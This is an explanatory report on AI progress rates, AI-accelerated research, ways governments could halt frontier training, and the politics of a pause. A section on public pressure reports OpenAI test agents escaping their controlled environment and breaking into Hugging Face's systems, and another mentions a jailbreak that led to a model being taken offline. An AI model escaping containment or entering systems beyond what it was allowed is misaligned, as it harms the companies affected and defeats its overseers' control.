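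The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI found that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. If staff gave agents equal amounts of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If staff grew more confident and made the harder work three quarters of the total, the rate would fall to about 39% without any change in the models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, which makes a slow rise in success rates hard to interpret.

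Naam also lists the objections that the ECI may be the wrong basis for comparison and that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. The first affects the ratios but not the low success rates. Nobody outside Anthropic can test the second, because the company has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Noah Smith, who published an earlier essay by Naam on his blog, calls himself agnostic and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since AI is improving so fast either way.

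How much the gap matters in practice depends on how fast the length of tasks AI can complete in real work grows. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's tests, a factor of 33 would be a delay of about 18 months. The delay would be about two years at the growth rate of OpenAI's 50% horizon, and nearly eight years at the much less certain rate of the 80% horizon.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

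In September 2026 Anthropic found that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of development for a sustained period. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to the assessment, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

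The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. On those numbers, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, so METR's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's finding. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

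METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. METR also notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Part of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate.

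Anthropic could also have sped up without speeding up the frontier, which depends on whichever developer is ahead at the time. This would explain how Anthropic's rate nearly doubled while the ECI of the best models from any company kept rising by about 15 points a year.

Staff reports are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions about automated research from a small staff survey. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

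OpenAI's data show that use of AI agents can grow a lot before results do. The agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and in October the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. Yet the company's index has risen by only 16.4 points a year, and staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

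Faster research does not have to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more human labour or training compute. In their basic model this happens when:

a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage by which algorithms improve faster when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and AI's contribution stays the same. It is below 1 if ideas become harder to find quickly enough.
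- b is the percentage by which algorithms improve faster when AI capability rises by 1%.
- c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

With invented values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. AI then speeds up research, but the growth rate still declines unless developers add staff or compute. If b rose to 1.3, the sum would be 0.4 + 1.3 × 0.5 = 1.05, and growth would accelerate without those additions. The acceleration could later end if a shortage of data or of compute for experiments lowered b or c.

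Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by 9%. The loop would need 15%, so its estimated strength is about three fifths of what is required. Naam (2026) draws on the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Both estimates predate METR's assessment.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence for a runaway acceleration. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace although its compute grew no faster, which counts against the view that compute strictly limits research. This also weakens Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of long delays, which assumes that compute rather than research labour is the limit. Davidson still thinks a compute bottleneck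 could appear later. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident in that conclusion.

### Stopped, slowed or confined to tests?

Progress has not stopped. New models still beat old ones on measures that leave room for improvement, and FrontierMath Tier 4 scores stopped rising only because no problems were left to solve. Even the data Naam uses against the benchmarks show improvement. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

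Progress has not slowed on tasks that a program can check. The ECI has risen steadily since late 2024, and METR's horizons are growing faster than their long-run average. It is less certain whether progress on real work has slowed. The 80% horizon at OpenAI seems to be growing slowly, but there is no comparable record from 2024 or 2025, so nobody can tell whether it used to grow faster.

Benchmark gains only partly carry over to real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard the institute expects of its employees. A forecaster who converts benchmark scores directly into hours of human labour will therefore overestimate what AI can do, at least for work that has to be reliable. This gap could persist in Cunningham and colleagues' model,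 where AI can become much better at improving AI without improving as much at everything else.

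## By what means could governments halt AI development?

To halt AI development, a government would have to stop developers from using large numbers of chips for training. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States instead require developers to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents, and some let officials keep a model off the market. A developer that complies can still train stronger models.

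| Measure | What it acts on | Who must comply | How officials would find a breach | How it could fail | Would it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting rules | Information about models | Large developers | Audits, whistleblowers | The developer reports a risk and trains anyway | No |
| Power to block a model | Release | The developer | The model is still on sale | The developer uses the model in-house | No |
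| Licences for training runs | Permission to use compute | Developers above a set size | Data centre records, inspections | The regulator approves every application | Only if the regulator refuses |
| Compute cap | Compute per training run | Anyone with enough chips | Chip counts and running times | Better methods need less compute | Yes, above the cap |
| Limits on data centres | Sites and electricity | Builders and operators | Permits, satellite images | Developers use existing sites or build abroad | Only if existing capacity is too small |
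| Control of chip production | New chips | A few manufacturers and suppliers | Factory inspections, sales records | Existing chips remain in use | Gradually |
| International agreement | Any of the above | States | Inspectors, chip registers, intelligence services | A state cheats or withdraws | Yes, if its terms ban training and every capable state joins |

### What existing AI laws stop

The European Union's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill use the same threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, for different purposes. The bill would ban training any model above it during the pause. The AI Act requires a developer whose model passes it to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it, but only in the EU market.

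California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are also reporting laws. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* lists their common elements, which include public safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and reports on the risks of models that a company uses internally. The reports on internal use cover models that a rule applying only to released models would miss, but filing one does not interrupt a training run.

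SB 53 could restrain training indirectly, because a large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes. If a developer committed in its framework to stop training at a certain level of danger, the state could fine it for continuing. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish their reasons. The maximum fine is also only $1 million per violation, while Anthropic recently spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

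### Blocking a finished model

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter under export-control law, restricting access from abroad and by foreign nationals in the United States. It apparently did so because of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safety restrictions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that Anthropic could comply only by disabling its most capable models for everyone, and that the company said the flaw could already be reproduced in rival systems.

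A government can therefore block a model within a day, without a new law. But the letter restricted access and did not restrict training, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Requiring longer safety tests before release would not restrict training either, though it may slow competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supposes that Chinese developers gain about six months of progress by learning from American models. If so, delaying releases by six months would leave them without new American models to learn from for about that long.

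IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Shutting down a running model does not prevent its developer from training another.

### Licences and compute thresholds

Under a licensing scheme, a developer has to apply before a large training run, and the regulator can refuse. Whether this amounts to a government halt depends on how the regulator uses that power. The Frontier Act would create such a scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would enforce the act, and states could no longer pass their own rules. Mowshowitz objects that if this official had no interest in enforcement, nobody else could step in. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that risk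 assessments are subjective, so rules based on them are vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

A compute cap leaves less to an official's judgement. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, ten thousand of them would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they trained one model can calculate whether the developer could have exceeded the cap.

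The effect of a legal limit depends largely on which development methods it covers. A cap on pretraining alone would leave a developer free to improve an existing model with reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the shift to such methods undermines laws that treat the scale of pretraining as the main bottleneck. Developers could also split one large run into several small ones, each starting from the previous model's weights. The Sanders–Casar bill closes part of this gap by forbidding developers to modify or fine-tune advanced systems during the pause.

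OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different kind of threshold in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants companies to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

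A developer cannot get around a perplexity limit by training more efficiently, because the limit applies to the result of training. But perplexity, like the loss, depends on the test text and how it is divided into tokens, and it misses much of what reinforcement learning adds. That is a good reason to include the "other measurements" Pachocki wants. He has not specified an initial limit, and he proposes an agreement among companies, although a legislature could adopt the same limit.

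### How quickly would a fixed cap leak?

A cap on compute holds back AI less and less as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a training run at the cap has this much effective compute after t years:

effective compute = cap × g^t

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes log 10 / log g years to grow tenfold. That is about 2.1 years when g is 3 and about 1.3 years when g is 6.

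| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute at 3 times a year | Effective compute at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the cap | 6 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

For example, Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. With efficiency tripling each year, a developer could train an equally good model within the threshold after about three and a half years. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would take a little over two years.

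The cap would still slow progress, because without it effective compute would grow tenfold in about one year, by Genewein and colleagues' estimate.

To hold effective compute constant, the government would have to lower the cap each year by the same factor that algorithmic efficiency rises. If that factor is 3, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after five years. A hundred H100s could do that much computation in 12 days, so the law would by then apply to many universities and small companies.

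A cap could also slow efficiency gains. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers couldn't find out which if they weren't allowed to train large models. In an invented example, efficiency triples in the first year and the exponent on that 3 then shrinks by a third each year, giving yearly factors of 3, about 2.1, about 1.6 and so on. Effective compute would grow tenfold in about three years but never pass 27 times the cap.

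How much a compute cap slows research depends on what it limits. A limit on the size of each training run leaves developers free to use their remaining chips for thousands of small experiments and gives them a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research would slow discoveries more, because it would restrict those experiments too.

A training cap does not prevent improvements that need no training. For example, a different harness alone sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

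### Limits on data centres and on what they may do

Data centres are hard to hide, since the largest AI sites now draw about a gigawatt of power. Under a construction ban, officials could detect most breaches using building permits, grid connections and satellite images. But developers could replace the chips at existing sites with newer ones. If computing power per watt kept rising by about 40% a year, the same electricity would support more than five times as much computing power after five years.

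The bill against new data centres proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would also ban related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The export ban would make it harder for American companies to move their chips abroad, but developers could still devote more of the existing chips to training.

The AI Futures Project proposes rules on how companies divide their compute. A company would have to use less of it to develop frontier models, and could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. An inspector would have to distinguish these uses, which isn't always easy. For instance, a model being trained with reinforcement learning spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does when serving customers.

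Slower connections between chips would help enforce such a division. When developers spread a training run over many racks of chips, the racks must exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas a rack that serves customers needs to send out little more than text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second between racks with ones that carry 100 megabytes. Alternatively, devices on the cables could verify that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second.

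For a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each, sending one full update takes 5 seconds at 400 gigabytes a second, more than five hours at 100 megabytes a second, and 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Serving customers takes far less bandwidth. By the post's figures for Google, a rack with the power of 100 H100s processes about 6,000 tokens a second, which at four bytes per token is roughly 25 kilobytes a second. However, the bandwidth limit would rule out services such as video, and developers would look for training methods that exchange less data.

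### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 a team of 26 researchers published a working paper on how governments could make a pause last for about ten years. Their plan, which they call a hardwired pause, is to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models, for example to answer a customer's question. One of the team, the computer scientist David Krueger, founded a non-profit that warns the public about AI risks and wants an indefinite moratorium. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), Krueger argues that a moratorium on new data centres would not be enough without control of the chips.

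The plan has these main steps:

1. Governments find and register the chips that can already train frontier models, and verify that nobody is using them to do so.
2. Manufacturers stop making such chips and switch to inference-only ones.
3. As the new chips become available, owners phase out the old ones.

The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explained the design in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Training requires certain operations that inference doesn't, and an inference-only chip would restrict them. Governments could also require the chips to run only models that have passed a safety standard. Even stolen or smuggled chips would be of no practical use for training a new frontier model, whether by a person or by an AI system trying to build its successor.

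The most restrictive version builds one model's weights into the chip. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes one from the start-up Taalas that runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It generates almost 17,000 tokens a second, about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's chips, but a customer who wants a different model has to buy a new chip. That is a serious drawback while leading models change every few months, but a pause would largely remove it. Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by current standards, so the chip does not demonstrate that the design works for a frontier model.

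#### Why chips are a practical target

Few companies can make the equipment that advanced chips require. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen describe the supply chain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. Fast memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to *Building the Pause Button* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause.

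China is the most likely exception. PauseAI notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make AI chips with older lithography machines, although many of the chips are defective. Fithian says China still needs some components from abroad. He thinks the other countries could slow a Chinese programme a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree to one.

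Existing AI chips are expensive, and their owners usually declare them for tax purposes, so there are extensive records of them. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. Anyone evading a halt would also need a great many chips. Fithian estimates GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Going well beyond Astra would require diverting even more chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else.

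#### Could it last a decade?

The Mint article says the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Rapid gains would make a pause that long very hard to maintain. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, it would rise 59,000-fold, and a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take two.

Even the 0.1% of chips that governments might miss could matter. The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, so 0.1% is 15,000. If each of Astra's 100,000 chips does the work of 2.5 H100s, Astra's training used about 17 times as much computing power as all the chips governments missed. With efficiency tripling each year, someone who controlled all of those chips could match Astra in about two and a half years. For the gap to last ten years, efficiency could grow by no more than about a third each year.

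This is close to a worst case, because the missing chips would probably have many different owners, and matching Astra is easier than surpassing it. But it shows that a ten-year pause requires slowing research as well as hardware. The proposed exceptions for internationally governed "scientific preserves" would make slowing research harder, because researchers there could use training-capable chips for declared work, and some of that work might reveal more efficient methods.

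#### Assumptions and objections

The ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. They do not have to trust each other, but the verification must be reliable, and Fithian acknowledges that the tools for it are still in development. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

The paper lists other difficulties. Governments may lose patience, the first count of chips may miss too many, and factories would need strict monitoring. The companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

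Another objection is that inference-only chips can still be used to improve AI. They can let existing models reason for longer, which improves results without any training. They can also generate the practice answers for reinforcement learning, so that a developer would need only a much smaller number of hidden chips to adjust the weights. Restricting the chips to approved models would not fully prevent this, because approved models can also generate useful training data.

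The plan does have a clear advantage over a simple cap. Under a cap, the stock of chips that can train models keeps growing, so a large compute overhang could build up before the restriction ends. A hardwired pause shrinks that stock, so a government that later abandoned the pause would need time to build new training chips.

### An international halt and an "off switch"

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. A US-only halt could therefore hold back the world's frontier for several months, perhaps more than a year, before a Chinese developer moved past it.

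The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, has the most detailed plan for a joint halt. Governments would first build an off switch, the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous AI development and use, before deciding to use it. MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes the tools. The paper points out that if a dangerous model already exists, controls on training matter less and governments have to restrict inference. An off switch that covered only training could therefore come too late.

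*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to impose the halt itself. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. Members would register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and let inspectors check how the owners use them. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

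The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes breaches harder to detect. A fixed cap becomes less effective as AI methods become more efficient, and the ban addresses this because fewer people could legally look for such methods. The ban is also the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper and test it on a small computer, whereas a large training run needs a building full of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI methods could make the agreement less effective.

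#### Can rivals verify compliance?

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a LessWrong post, argues that inspectors can't verify how people use chips, and that governments should control chip production because a factory is harder to hide than a data centre. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that low-tech methods are enough to verify chip use. Under its proposal, inspectors from both countries would work inside the AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs.

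Inspectors of this kind could probably detect a large project at a known company, since hundreds of people would have to keep it secret. They would be little help against a military programme at an undeclared site. To find such a site, governments need to know where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could introduce within about a year to check the location, owner and use of exported chips. These methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

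Verification also has to detect a breach early enough for other states to respond. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was designed around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke the agreement. *AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, proposes using breakout time to choose the threshold for an AI pause.

Breakout time, which is how long a secret project would need to overtake the paused frontier, shrinks if countries keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Both countries comply, but their compute keeps growing. Suppose that a country could overtake the frontier in 12 months by secretly diverting a tenth of its chips, and that its rival needs three months to notice and respond. If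 the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, diverting a tenth would let the country overtake the frontier in less than five months after one year of growth, and in less than two months after two years. After about a year and a half, the rival would no longer have enough time to respond, even if algorithms did not improve.

Critics also doubt that a treaty would hold. The Washington Free Beacon notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear states. It credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with preventing further spread. Eichengreen and his co-authors think the same history makes an agreement worth trying. The nuclear record is not good enough for a halt, because a single country with enough chips could restart progress at the frontier.

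Some international agreements would restrict AI development without halting it. According to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a ban on a few dangerous uses would be the most feasible, followed by tests before release and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Even the speed limit would allow training to continue.

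### The minimum conditions for an effective halt

To halt AI development, governments would need binding rules in every country where someone could train a model more capable than today's best. Those countries currently include at least the United States and China, plus any country to which their developers could move enough chips. The rules would have to cover all training that makes models more capable, including reinforcement learning and changes to existing models. Governments would also need to know where nearly all the large computing clusters are, and be able to detect and stop a secret training run before it finishes.

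Inspections might be enough to enforce a halt of a year or so, because developers would not have much time to improve their methods and inspectors could concentrate on a small number of very large sites. Setting up the inspections quickly would be harder.

A halt of five or ten years would also require control over new chips, because otherwise a secret training run would take less and less time. Governments would also have to deal with better algorithms, either by repeatedly lowering the threshold or by restricting research. Both would affect far more people than a ban on the largest training runs, and neither is easy to enforce. The available tools are therefore much better suited to a short halt than to a long one.

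## Will governments impose a halt?

A binding halt to frontier training is unlikely before 2029, mainly because President Donald Trump opposes one and can veto any bill imposing it. But political pressure for restrictions has grown quickly since July 2026, and many American communities already limit data centre construction.

### Where the pressure comes from

In a September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

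Wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes another September survey, in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too. But voters may care less about this race than politicians do. In the poll Labow describes, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as highly important, far fewer than gave human control that rating.

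Many of the public's fears also concern harms that a government could address without a halt. In an October poll covered by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, the fear that best fits a ban on training.

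A break-in in July did the most to strengthen these fears. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On a ChinaTalk podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many journalists had dismissed earlier warnings as speculation or the product of artificial tests, and that an attack on a real company changed their minds. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, was not surprised that a model told to hack had done so, and he thought it was a very big step from there to extinction.

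Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called for a slower pace in a September essay, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, WLRN reports. Some of the companies' employees went further and endorsed the ban and pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. One, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, told Cappelletti that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about extinction would have given the same answer. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes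 the result to high prices, the Iran war and concerns about corruption. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to slow AI down, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes.

Some of the winners do want a halt. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan proposes to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. William Lawrence, who won a House seat there, called for a pause on AI development. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democrats' agenda.

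### The votes needed in Congress

The new Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029, when Trump's term also ends. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majority at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs a majority in both houses, but a Senate minority can block it with a filibuster unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

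| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Votes to pass a bill despite a filibuster | 218 | 60 |
| Votes to override a veto if everyone votes | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed for an override | Up to 31 | 11 |

These numbers are based on every Democrat voting for a halt, and there is little sign that they would. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill had 12 co-sponsors after the election, all Democrats, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a commentary hostile to the bill. Neither version had received a hearing or a vote. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked even a modest measure, a Republican bill that would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down.

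Trump has given no indication that he would sign a halt. Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump* reports that he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and, after the election, declared himself fully in favour of "super intelligence", his name for AI. He had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress, but NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him as adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

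His alternative to legislation is self-regulation. In September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that broke it could keep training.

Congress can override a Trump veto when both parties consider a bill essential. It did so once in his first term, on the annual defence bill he vetoed in December 2020. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties now support adding provisions to this year's defence bill that would tighten controls on chip exports to China. These would slow Chinese developers but leave American ones free to train AI models. The Senate also voted 73 to 25 in November to advance a bill on federal permits and on protecting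 households from the cost of powering data centres. A large majority of senators is therefore willing to debate who should pay for AI's electricity, but there is no such majority for halting AI.

Wiblin thinks that mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protections and shutdown requirements might win enough votes to survive a veto. He also suggests that Congress could make companies protect their model weights from theft by China before they train more powerful models. If no company could meet the security standard, that training would have to stop, even though most of the legislators who voted for the law would have meant only to keep China from getting American models.

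A ban's wording could also have unintended effects. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders–Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. If either ability alone were enough, the ban might cover models that already exist.

Trump could also act without Congress, as his administration did when it took Claude Fable 5 offline. Because he can both block Congress and act alone, a change in his views would affect the outlook more than a few extra seats for either party would.

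### China's response

A halt in the United States alone would let Chinese developers catch up within months, so its supporters need Beijing to agree to one too. In his September essay, Amodei asked for global cooperation but also for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China, to keep the American lead. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run newspaper Global Times also dismissed the essay.

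Beijing was rejecting a slowdown on terms that would preserve its rival's advantage, not AI controls in general. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to speed up work on a system for managing the technology's security risks. Neither statement commits China to limiting training, and Chinese officials have not said what equal limits they would accept.

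Trump and Xi met later in September. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, Axios reported. Both could help negotiate a halt, but neither restricts development. Trump had said shortly before the meeting that "whoever wins AI, wins", which leaves little room for a deal in which both countries stop.

Wiblin argues that tighter export controls would strengthen the American position if Washington ever wanted a treaty. This is plausible, since a country falling behind gains more from a mutual pause. But the controls also reinforce Beijing's suspicion that calls for safety are meant to hold China back. Xi would find it hard to accept a treaty that kept the controls in place while both countries stopped training.

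### The money at stake

AI companies and their supporters spent heavily on the elections, with mixed results. Elon Musk alone gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports pro-AI candidates, started with more than $100 million but lost the only competitive general-election race it entered. Campaigns and outside groups also spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative.

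The industry's size protects it from a halt more than its donations do. AI construction accounts for more than 1% of American economic output, so a sudden halt would hurt builders, chipmakers and anyone whose pension is invested in them. The day after the election, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell about 9%, while Nvidia's fell only 1.5%. If investors had begun to expect a ban on training, Nvidia would probably have lost far more. This suggests that investors were more worried about permits for data centres than about an end to AI development, though the evidence is limited because prices may already have reflected a Democratic victory.

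### Data centres: the restraint already in force

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters declined to add a review for industrial projects. Other trackers' totals differ slightly because they include different measures. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count of 44 successful restrictions, nearly half of them in Ohio.

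Several news reports exaggerated by treating the 40 results as outright rejections of data centres. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six localities that banned construction and stopped planned facilities. Many of the other measures apply only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, places a ten-year ban on any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A developer could stay below that threshold with a cooling system that reuses water.

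Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) that the voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A town that rejects a data center for those reasons has not voted to end AI research.

#### How much capacity do the limits affect?

Local bans on data centers have had very little effect so far. More than 300 bans have delayed only three projects, with a total capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts developers expect to bring online by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and many towns with a ban probably had no large project to stop.

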